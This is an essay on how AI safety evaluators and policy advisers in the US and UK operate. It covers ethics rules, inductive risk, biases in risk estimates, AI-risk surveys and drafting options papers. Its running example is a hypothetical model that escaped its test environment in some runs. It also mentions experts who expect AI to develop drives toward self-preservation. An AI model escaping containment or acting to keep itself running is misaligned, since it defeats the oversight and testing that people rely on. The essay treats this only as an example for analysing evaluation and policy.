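American conflict-of-interest law deals mostly with officials' financial interests, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for officials to take part in a "particular matter", such as a contract or an investigation, that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer.

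Under the U.S. Code (*18 USC 208*), taking part in a matter includes "recommendation, the rendering of advice, investigation", so Pielke's distinction between brokers and advocates makes no difference here. An evaluator who owns shares in the company under test breaks the law by running the test, even if the report is even-handed. To avoid this, the evaluator can sell the shares, stay out of the matter (recusal), or get a written waiver. Small holdings in publicly traded companies are exempt, but shares in a private AI company are not covered by that exemption.

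A second rule, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers situations where an official may appear biased even with nothing to gain. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), officials should stay out of a matter if someone close to them is a party to it and a reasonable person would question their impartiality. This includes a former employer for one year after the official leaves. The agency can still authorise the official to take part if the government's need outweighs the doubt, and it may consider how hard it would be to reassign the work. That difficulty could be a strong argument for authorisation at a testing centre with very few specialists.

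The rule applies only to matters with specific parties, such as a contract or a permit. It doesn't cover general rulemaking, as the CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* explains. Someone who left Anthropic last month would probably have to avoid testing Anthropic's models, but could immediately start working on guidance for testing every company's models. That seems backwards if the worry is influence over policy, because the guidance affects far more companies. Section 208 covers more, because rules aimed at one industry can count as a particular matter, but it applies only if the official still has a financial interest.

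According to its closing note, the impartiality rule gives no reason to exclude employees from a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. An evaluator therefore has no duty to step aside for expecting AI to end in disaster, or for thinking the danger is absurd. Membership of an AI safety group matters only if it is active. An official who helps to run the group or acts as its spokesperson should avoid matters in which it is a party, but paying dues or donating isn't enough to trigger the rule.

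An official can comply with all of this and still lose the job. In April 2026 the American centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost his within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The impartiality rule would at most have barred him from matters involving Anthropic for a year after he left the company. The ethics rules don't require replacing a director who can't work on a leading developer's models. That restriction would be awkward, but whether it should rule someone out of leading the centre is a political judgement.

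### Temporary advisers and staff on loan

A "special government employee" is someone the government takes on for no more than 130 days in any 365. The category exists so agencies can use outside experts who won't give up their other work. Unlike ordinary employees, special government employees may accept outside pay for doing their government job. The Hatch Act restricts them only while they are on government business. Section 208 still applies to them.

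David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shows how much the category permits. He sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Ethics waivers allowed him to work on AI policy. During that time he helped shape an executive order against state AI laws and kept co-hosting a podcast. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham". Sacks answered that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that selling his holdings had cost him a lot of money.

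The 130-day limit is hard for outsiders to check. In a letter published in September 2025, Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. His firm said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as adviser. Reuters reported that he stepped down in March 2026, telling an interviewer that his time as a special government employee was up, and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump later asked that council for its report on AI risk.

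Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest bothered him less than Sacks's judgement. People who distrust safety-motivated experts often have a similar complaint about their judgement, which waivers and recusals cannot resolve.

Universities and some non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, usually for up to two years, and may keep paying them. These experts are subject to the Hatch Act, section 1913 and section 208 much as ordinary employees are. Reich, the philosopher who worked for the US institute at no cost to it, was on public service leave from Stanford, and a Stanford programme helped to make that possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. An outside employer's interests count as the official's own, so an expert on loan from a university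 should not help decide whether the agency gives that university a grant, but can usually advise on AI policy in general.

### Fellows in Congress

Congress has had little technical staff of its own since it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how lobbyists, companies and outside groups now supply technical expertise instead. Embedded fellows also help, drafting questions and sometimes bills for a member or a committee. Their sponsors include scientific societies, universities and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose funding has been controversial.

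Executive-branch impartiality rules don't cover these fellows, because each chamber of Congress writes its own. Under the House Ethics Manual, members may not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the Senate, a fellow who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the chamber's code of conduct, and the fellow's supervisor reports the outside pay.

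What counts as a benefit is unclear when the sponsor is a charity. A company gains money from a favourable clause in a bill, but a foundation that wants stricter AI laws gains only the law itself. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, would keep fellows off any issue on which their funder has specific policy interests. That rule would be clear, but it would bar most AI fellows from working on AI, which is the reason offices want them.

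### British civil servants and special advisers

UK AISI's permanent staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code applies to them. The Code's four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Objectivity means giving ministers advice that is based on evidence and presents the options and facts accurately, including inconvenient facts. Impartiality means judging each case on its merits and serving governments of different parties equally well.

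Unlike an honest broker, a civil servant normally includes a recommendation in a written submission to a minister, and the Code does not prevent the evaluator from writing "I would seek the power to delay". The evaluator must be fair to the other options, keep personal political views from determining the advice, and help carry out whatever the minister decides.

British civil servants need clearance before they publish anything that draws on official information or experience. Senior staff, and those in the grades just below them, may not speak publicly or write to newspapers about matters of national political controversy. The US Hatch Act has no comparable restrictions. As AI regulation becomes a bigger election issue, British evaluators will be able to say less about it in public, while their American counterparts remain free to speak in their own time.

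When civil servants give evidence to a parliamentary committee, they speak for their ministers and under their direction. They can explain the government's policy, but they aren't supposed to discuss the merits of the alternatives. They may generally own shares, but they may not take part in decisions that could affect their value, and they need permission for outside work that might affect their job.

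Special advisers are temporary civil servants whom ministers choose personally. They are exempt from the duties of objectivity and impartiality, and can tell a minister which option would please the party. But they can't manage permanent civil servants or authorise spending, and they lose their posts when the minister leaves. They too must stay out of public political controversy. A safety-motivated expert in this post could argue for compulsory testing inside the department, but could rarely do so in a newspaper.

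### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain also relies on outside scientists who sit on advisory committees and keep their university jobs. The psychiatrist David Nutt chaired one of these, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In early 2009 he published a journal article estimating that horse riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked him for the comparison.

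That July, Nutt argued in a lecture at King's College London that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He also criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter legal class against his council's advice, and accused Smith of distorting and devaluing scientific research. A research centre published the lecture in October, and within days the new Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, told him to resign.

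Johnson said he couldn't allow public confusion between scientific advice and government policy. In a letter to the Guardian, he added that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. He didn't say that Nutt had the science wrong, and the government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, agreed that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco.

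Nutt replied that he had been speaking as an academic about his own subject. He said that scientists' advice would lose its value if they couldn't take part in debates about science and policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

Both men had a point. Most of the lecture was about evidence, and a scientist who may not repeat published findings in a lecture hall has little independence as an adviser. But Nutt also attacked a decision that ministers had the authority to make, and few listeners would have distinguished his views as a professor from his views as chairman of the council. Pielke had made much the same complaint about Kass and Pachauri.

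Under the government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, published in March 2010, independent advisers may publish their research, speak to the media, and make their advice public even if it conflicts with policy. They should make clear in what capacity they are speaking and respect the government's right to weigh factors other than science. Ministers should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting its advice, and should explain publicly why they rejected it. Under an early draft, ministers and advisers were also supposed to reach "a shared position". That phrase was removed after scientists objected, but under the final text each side should still avoid undermining "mutual trust".

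These principles would have protected most of what Nutt said. They might not have saved his post, because a minister can always claim that trust has gone, and nobody outside the government rules on whether that is true. They also don't apply to the government's own scientists. An outside professor on an advisory committee may tell a newspaper that the government is ignoring test results, but an evaluator at UK AISI who read the same results has to tell the minister instead.

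### The posts compared

The table sets out the usual position for each post. "No rule" marks a gap in the rules described above.

| Post | Recommend inside? | Argue in public? | Meet legislators? | Outside pay or company equity? | Disclosure and recusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing staff and career officials | Yes, through official channels | Yes in their own time, without confidential data; at work, for administration positions | Yes, on request or through official channels; privately as citizens | No outside pay for the government job; equity may require sale, recusal or a waiver | Many file financial reports; one-year recusal over a former employer. No rule on beliefs or donations to causes |
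| US political appointees | Yes | Yes, for the administration | Yes, for the administration | As for career officials | Senior appointees file public financial reports. No rule on beliefs |
| US special government employees | Yes | Yes; the Hatch Act applies only on government business | Yes, with the same lobbying limits when at work | Outside pay allowed; equity may require recusal or a waiver | Financial reports, often confidential. No rule that the days worked be public |
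| US staff on loan from universities | Yes | As for career officials | As for career officials | The university may pay; equity as for career officials | Recusal where the university has a financial interest. No rule on its donors' policy aims |
| Fellows in Congress | Yes, to the member or committee | No rule specific to fellows; the office decides | Yes, this is the job | The sponsor may pay. No ban on equity specific to fellows | Senate supervisors report outside pay; House duties may not benefit the sponsor. No rule on whether a policy win is a benefit |
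| UK civil servants, including UK AISI staff | Yes, with the options set out fairly | Only with clearance on official matters; senior staff not on national political controversy | Yes, on ministers' behalf | Outside work may need permission; shares allowed, but not decisions affecting their value | Declare relevant interests to the department. No rule on beliefs, provided that political views don't determine the advice |
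| UK special advisers | Yes, including on party grounds | Rarely, and not on political controversy | Yes, for the minister | Outside work may need permission; the department may require changes to holdings | Declare interests to the department. No rule on beliefs |
| UK independent scientific advisers | Yes | Yes, making clear in what capacity | No rule in the 2010 principles | Generally yes | Declare interests to the committee and withdraw where they conflict. No rule on when criticism undermines "mutual trust" |

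## Where value judgements enter a technical assessment

Even an evaluator who follows every rule of the post, recommends nothing and owns no shares has to make a value judgement when a minister asks whether a model is safe enough to release. No test can settle that question, because testing never proves a model harmless. To answer "yes", the evaluator has to decide how much doubt is tolerable, and that depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

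### The argument

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of this argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make ethical judgements in doing science. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

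A little algebra shows where the threshold lies. Suppose the evaluator has weighed the four escapes in fifty runs along with everything else known about the model, and puts the chance that it would do serious harm after release at 4%. The minister can hold the model back or let the company release it. Holding back a harmless model is a false alarm, with cost *a*. Releasing a harmful one is a miss, with cost *b*. If *p* is the probability of harm, holding back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. So the minister should hold the model back when

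*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose one minister thinks a miss would be 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The risk threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so a model with a 4% risk is safe enough. If another minister thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, and the same model's release has to be delayed.

The formula simplifies by assuming that holding the model back prevents the harm completely and that someone can measure both kinds of mistake on one scale. It also gives awkward results when one mistake is far worse than the other. If a miss would be a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and no evaluator can tell whether a new model's risk is above or below that. A minister who thinks mainly about human extinction may therefore want to hold back almost any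 powerful model, whatever the tests find, which a minister who thinks about ordinary damage will find absurd.

An evaluator who calls a model "safe enough" has decided for the minister, perhaps without noticing, how to weigh the harm of approving a dangerous model against the harm of blocking a safe one.

### Reporting the number and stopping there

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide how to act. He pointed out that a single finding can inform many decisions, and no one standard of proof would suit them all. A batch of vaccine, for example, might be pure enough to give to animals but not to children.

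This is good advice for the evaluator. Both ministers can use "about 4%", while "safe enough" would mislead one of them. Giving the figure also leaves it to someone voters can remove to weigh the consequences.

Officials can ask experts about the probability and the threshold separately. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), presents a survey of 111 national security experts that IST ran with the Future of Life Institute. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That 61% could include people with high estimates and people with low thresholds. An official would want to tell these groups apart, because new test results might change the minds of the first but probably not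 the second.

Often the evaluator can't honestly give one number. Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, argued in 2013 that scientists can then give a range, or say only that something is possible, and keep weakening the claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They don't have to weigh the consequences of error for a statement that is practically certain. Four escapes in fifty runs is a rate of 8%, but the evaluator can safely report that, allowing for chance, the true rate in that test environment could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

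The minister, though, wants to know about harm in the world, and an equally safe range for that might run from 0.1% to 30%. That range contains both ministers' thresholds, so neither can use it to decide what to do. Betz could fairly respond that nobody knows more than this, and that a minister who has to act on so little should at least be aware of it. But ministers tend to ask for a best guess next, which returns the evaluator to the original problem.

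### Choices made before there is a number

Critics of this reply say that value judgements have already gone into the number the evaluator reports. Rudner anticipated the reply and argued that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis. This sounds a bit like a verbal trick, since Jeffrey's scientist can have a degree of belief without "accepting" anything. The criticism is stronger when applied to how people produce data.

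In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas examined research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist has to put each growth in a category rather than record a probability that it is cancerous. Calling a borderline growth cancerous makes it more likely that the government will regulate a harmless dose, while calling it benign makes it more likely that people will get cancer.

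AI tests have borderline cases too. Suppose that in three of the forty-six quiet runs, the model found a way out of the test environment but didn't use it. Counting those runs as escapes would raise the rate from 8% to 14%, and the evaluator could defend either figure.

Choosing the size of a test involves a similar judgement. Even if the model had never escaped in fifty runs, it might still be one that escapes 6% of the time, since such a model would get through fifty runs without escaping about once in twenty-two attempts. To rule out an escape rate of 1% with similar confidence, the evaluator would need about 300 clean runs. The extra runs cost money and may delay a release, so an evaluator who decides that fifty is enough is also judging how much a missed danger matters.

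Then the evaluator has to put the result into words. Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), argued that even scientists with precise beliefs have to fit them into whatever format their audience uses, and the fit is rarely exact. IPCC climate reports use a scale on which "very unlikely" means anything up to 10%. A 4% risk is "very unlikely" on that scale, but the adviser should not give that phrase alone to the minister with the 1% threshold. If no available phrase is accurate, the adviser has to choose which misunderstanding would do less damage.

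The directors of UK AISI made a value judgement when they told the Prime Minister there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A less worried director might have written that there was no reliable evidence they would fail. Both statements could be true, but the first puts the burden of proof on those who think the techniques will be adequate, and the second puts it on those who think they will fail.

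The critics are right that nobody can produce an estimate without such choices, but some of the choices may not affect the minister's decision. If counting the three doubtful runs raised the evaluator's estimate of harm from 4% to 5%, both ministers would decide as before, but if it raised the estimate from 0.5% to 4%, the more cautious minister would hold the model back instead of releasing it. An evaluator can therefore redo the estimate under other reasonable choices and tell the minister about any that would move it across a threshold a sensible person might hold. It also helps to define an escape and fix the number of runs before the test begins, and to have someone accountable to the minister approve both. Jeffrey's advice still holds for the final step, where the evaluator doesn't need to say "safe enough".

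Douglas drew a further distinction in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She thinks values may properly play an "indirect" role in science, by helping to decide how much evidence is enough, but not a "direct" role, as reasons for believing a claim. An evaluator who fears a catastrophe can fairly ask for 300 runs when colleagues would settle for 50. But the fear is not evidence about the model. An evaluator who raises the estimate from 4% to 10% because a miss would be terrible has counted *b* twice, once in the probability and again when the minister sets the threshold.

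### Why scientists may understate a danger

James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, complained in 2007 that his colleagues were too cautious in warning about sea level rise. The IPCC's report that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This left out any acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because nobody could model it well. Hansen thought a rise of several metres was a real danger. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, he wrote that glaciologists seemed more worried in private than in print, and suspected that scientists who played down the danger found it easier to get funding.

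The IPCC later moved closer to Hansen's view. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres under very high emissions and said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres. This supports Hansen's view that earlier projections were too low, but even two metres is well short of the five he had used as an illustration.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues found that climate scientists, often accused of alarmism, had underpredicted change more often than they had overpredicted it. They argued that this happens because scientists value restraint and moderation, and feel that a dramatic claim needs more proof than a dull one. The pattern comes from a limited set of predictions in one science, and the explanation is harder to establish than the pattern.

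Under the threshold formula, this could happen to an honest person. For the public, missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm. For a scientist's career, the false alarm may be worse, because colleagues remember who raised it, while a danger that everyone missed embarrasses no one in particular. A scientist who weighs the two errors by their effect on his or her career, even unconsciously, will wait for far more evidence than the public would want.

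AI researchers have their own reason to be careful. Their field's reputation suffered during the "AI winters", when earlier promises failed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where the academics were averse to speculating about the future and preferred rigorous results. The author thinks academics are still somewhat more cautious than others, but that discussing the subject now requires less speculation because so many capabilities already exist.

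Experts may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a small example. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked a panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete in 80% of attempts by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Someone who expects weaker models will probably expect less harm from them, though underestimating capabilities isn't the same as understating danger.

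### Why worried experts may overstate it

Recruitment can instead bias an assessment towards overestimating the risk. Suppose a hundred researchers estimate a risk, some too high and some too low, and the testing institutes attract mainly those with the highest estimates. The staff will then overestimate the risk on average, even though none of them has exaggerated. This does not follow if their estimates are higher because they know more than the others.

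Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some evidence for both possibilities. He asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and AI safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers also knew more of the relevant theory, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with it. Among all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

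Field concludes that communicating safety better should begin with explaining these concepts. That may be right, but people who already fear AI also have more reason to read about it. The safety group had perhaps ten people, most of them from one fellowship programme.

The figures that ministers see in the news come largely from individuals who chose to speak, and they are hard to compare. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports an estimate for the next decade. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A minister considering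 such measures therefore shouldn't read the 70% figure as a plain prediction.

Risk estimates given in words are no easier to compare than those given in numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US institute, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 40%.

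Both biases can affect the same person. An evaluator who privately expects disaster might, from professional habit, write that serious harm "cannot be excluded", a phrase that would also fit a one-in-a-billion risk. Raising the estimate slightly to correct for reticence makes it harder to interpret. It is better to state the probability, the event, the time span and the assumptions, and then ask a colleague who thinks the danger is overblown to check the reasoning.

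### Three surveys that seem to disagree

An evaluator can also compare a private estimate with what other researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its autumn 2023 survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey from summer 2024, in which a team at University College London (UCL) took a different approach. The table compares these two surveys with Field's.

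| Survey | Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted | The probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people received this wording) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, about 4% of those invited | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk (3,718 people answered this question) |
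| Field, published 2025 | 111 experts, 10% of those invited | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and whether such risks are generally overstated | 77% agreed with the first statement, 43% with the second |

The two results are compatible, though a campaigner could quote the first row to show that researchers fear extinction and an opponent could quote the second to show that they don't. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may well worry more about misinformation, which is happening already. Most homeowners have insurance, though few would name fire as their greatest worry. The UCL question only measures what concerns researchers most, so it can't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

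Field's two results seem harder to reconcile. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, presumably because they think the risk deserves researchers' attention but gets too much public attention. Similarly, half of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5% chance, but more than half of those asked about it thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

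### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people different wordings of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is odd, because the second outcome is included in the first and so can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

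The same answers also support several headlines. An adviser could truthfully report a median of 5%, or a mean three times as high, pulled up by a minority of very worried people. The adviser could also truthfully say that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

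Non-experts' answers can vary far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave the lowest estimates when they saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Nobody has shown that AI researchers' answers would shift as much, or that the lower answers are better.

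Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would one day exist. He also doubted that respondents had analysed the risks carefully. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders close to effective altruism.

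The complaint about the assumption is fair for the question on the long-run effects of such machines, but the three extinction questions didn't include it. Their medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The worry that alarmed people were more likely to respond is more serious, since 85% of those contacted didn't take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how different a self-selected group can be. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The wording, the answer format and more than two years of AI progress probably account for some of the gap.

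In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The median was also 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the result. The finding doesn't answer Dietterich's other point and may even strengthen it, since people who have hardly thought about a question are unlikely to have analysed it carefully. Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but she thinks they are useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

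The UCL survey has similar weaknesses. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the survey team kept responses from 4.3% of the people they invited. They also had to sort thousands of free-text answers into categories, much as the pathologists sorted rat livers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of this by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. "Existential risk" took 3.4%, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Grouping all of these together could give a figure as high as 12%, or a little less if some answers carried more than one label. Even then, a large majority of researchers put something else first.

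### Newer evidence

Both large surveys are more than two years old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but was slow to release the results. More recent surveys mostly ask other questions. In spring 2026, for example, 57.5% of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The 2023 results show that someone can expect a positive effect and still see a substantial chance of disaster.

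*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents chose a slower pace, and 38% a faster one. However, the 2023 survey asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, which isn't quite the same as asking whether they favoured a slowdown. Neither result gives a probability of catastrophe. Opinion may well have moved a long way, which would be unsurprising after three years of rapid progress, but an adviser should compare the samples and the exact questions before putting the two results side by side in a briefing.

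### Telling a minister that researchers disagree

Experts may not be the best judges of how divided they are. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,367 people in early 2017, including climate scientists, astrophysicists, and students and graduates of two universities. The climate scientists saw less expert disagreement about climate change than the students and graduates did, and they rated financial incentives as a less important cause of it (2.1 compared with 3.2, on a scale from 0 to 4). The scientists may have known their field better. Even so, an adviser who tells a minister only that "experts disagree" should expect the minister to wonder whether financial incentives are the reason.

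The evaluator might write something like this:

AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. In the largest survey to ask for a probability, conducted in 2023, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 5% or more, and over 40% put it at 10% or more. In a 2024 survey, only about 3% named such an outcome as their greatest worry, and most thought AI's benefits would at least balance its risks. Few of the people invited to either survey replied, and AI has advanced a great deal since. These opinions are also about all future AI, so they don't show how dangerous any particular model is.

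The last two sentences are there because a minister who has learned the threshold formula might use the survey's 5% as *p*. That would be a mistake, since the respondents were considering all the AI that anyone might ever build.

It also helps to explain what the disagreement is about. Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. People in one expect AI to remain a tool that its owners can switch off, and think talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Evidence can bear on which view is right, and the escape test is a small piece of that evidence. A minister who knows this can ask which results would change each side's mind, which is more useful than asking which side is larger.

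If the minister asks for the evaluator's own estimate, refusing would be unhelpful, and possibly a little misleading if the evaluator is frightened. The evaluator can say, "I'd put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 30%. That's well above the median in the surveys, and I took this job partly because I was worried." The minister can then consider whether the evaluator is too worried or the people surveyed are too calm.

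## How to set out policy options fairly

A legislator who has heard how likely an AI catastrophe might be still has to decide what to do, and may ask an adviser for an options paper, a short document that compares possible measures. Two guides cover most of what a good options paper needs. Eugene Bardach, who taught public policy at Berkeley, wrote *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* for students and working analysts. The UK Treasury publishes the Green Book for officials who appraise spending and regulation. Neither guide is about AI, but the procedure they describe applies to it fairly well.

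Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives is undecided about AI regulation. In December 2026, she asks a technical adviser to compare three federal proposals with passing no new law. The adviser privately fears an AI catastrophe and would like Congress to act.

### State the decision and who makes it

Bardach warns analysts against building a solution into the problem. Writing that there is too little shelter for homeless families more or less decides that shelters should be built, whereas "too many families are homeless" leaves other remedies open. "How should Congress stop dangerous AI?" would be a bad first line for the same reason, because it assumes that Congress should act.

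The question also has to fit the member's powers. She can't pass a law alone, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, so her question is which of these proposals, if any, to support when the new Congress meets. The paper should add that even if a bill passes, the Commerce Department will decide how to use its new powers, and an administration that dislikes regulation might barely use them.

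### List the options, including the ones you dislike

Bardach's first option is always to let present trends continue, and the Green Book has officials measure every other option against "business as usual". Much would happen even without a new federal law, so calling this option "do nothing" would be misleading. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, according to the Center for American Progress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

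The three federal proposals have a common core. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws. Hashim and colleagues describe these differences:

- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would assess the companies, and there would be no binding federal safety standards.
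- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Independent organisations would again do the checking, but a company would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government's testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

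Saying only that all three let the government "block" models leaves out who has to persuade whom. Under MONITOR, the company needs permission. Under the FRONTIER Act's original July version, the company could go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary had to justify the order at any hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

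The adviser should also date each description. The July version barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans among its six sponsors. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and the leading Republican, Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was still to come when Trahan released a summary of the revised version on 19 November. An adviser who relied on the July text would mislead the member about both state laws and Republican support.

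This adviser will probably find "no new federal law" the hardest option to describe fairly. Its supporters might want the paper to say that states and the White House are already acting, that a regulator would write rules for models that are obsolete by the time the rules apply, and that slow approvals would delay useful products. If the adviser can't present these arguments without contempt, a colleague should write them up.

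### Fix the criteria before scoring

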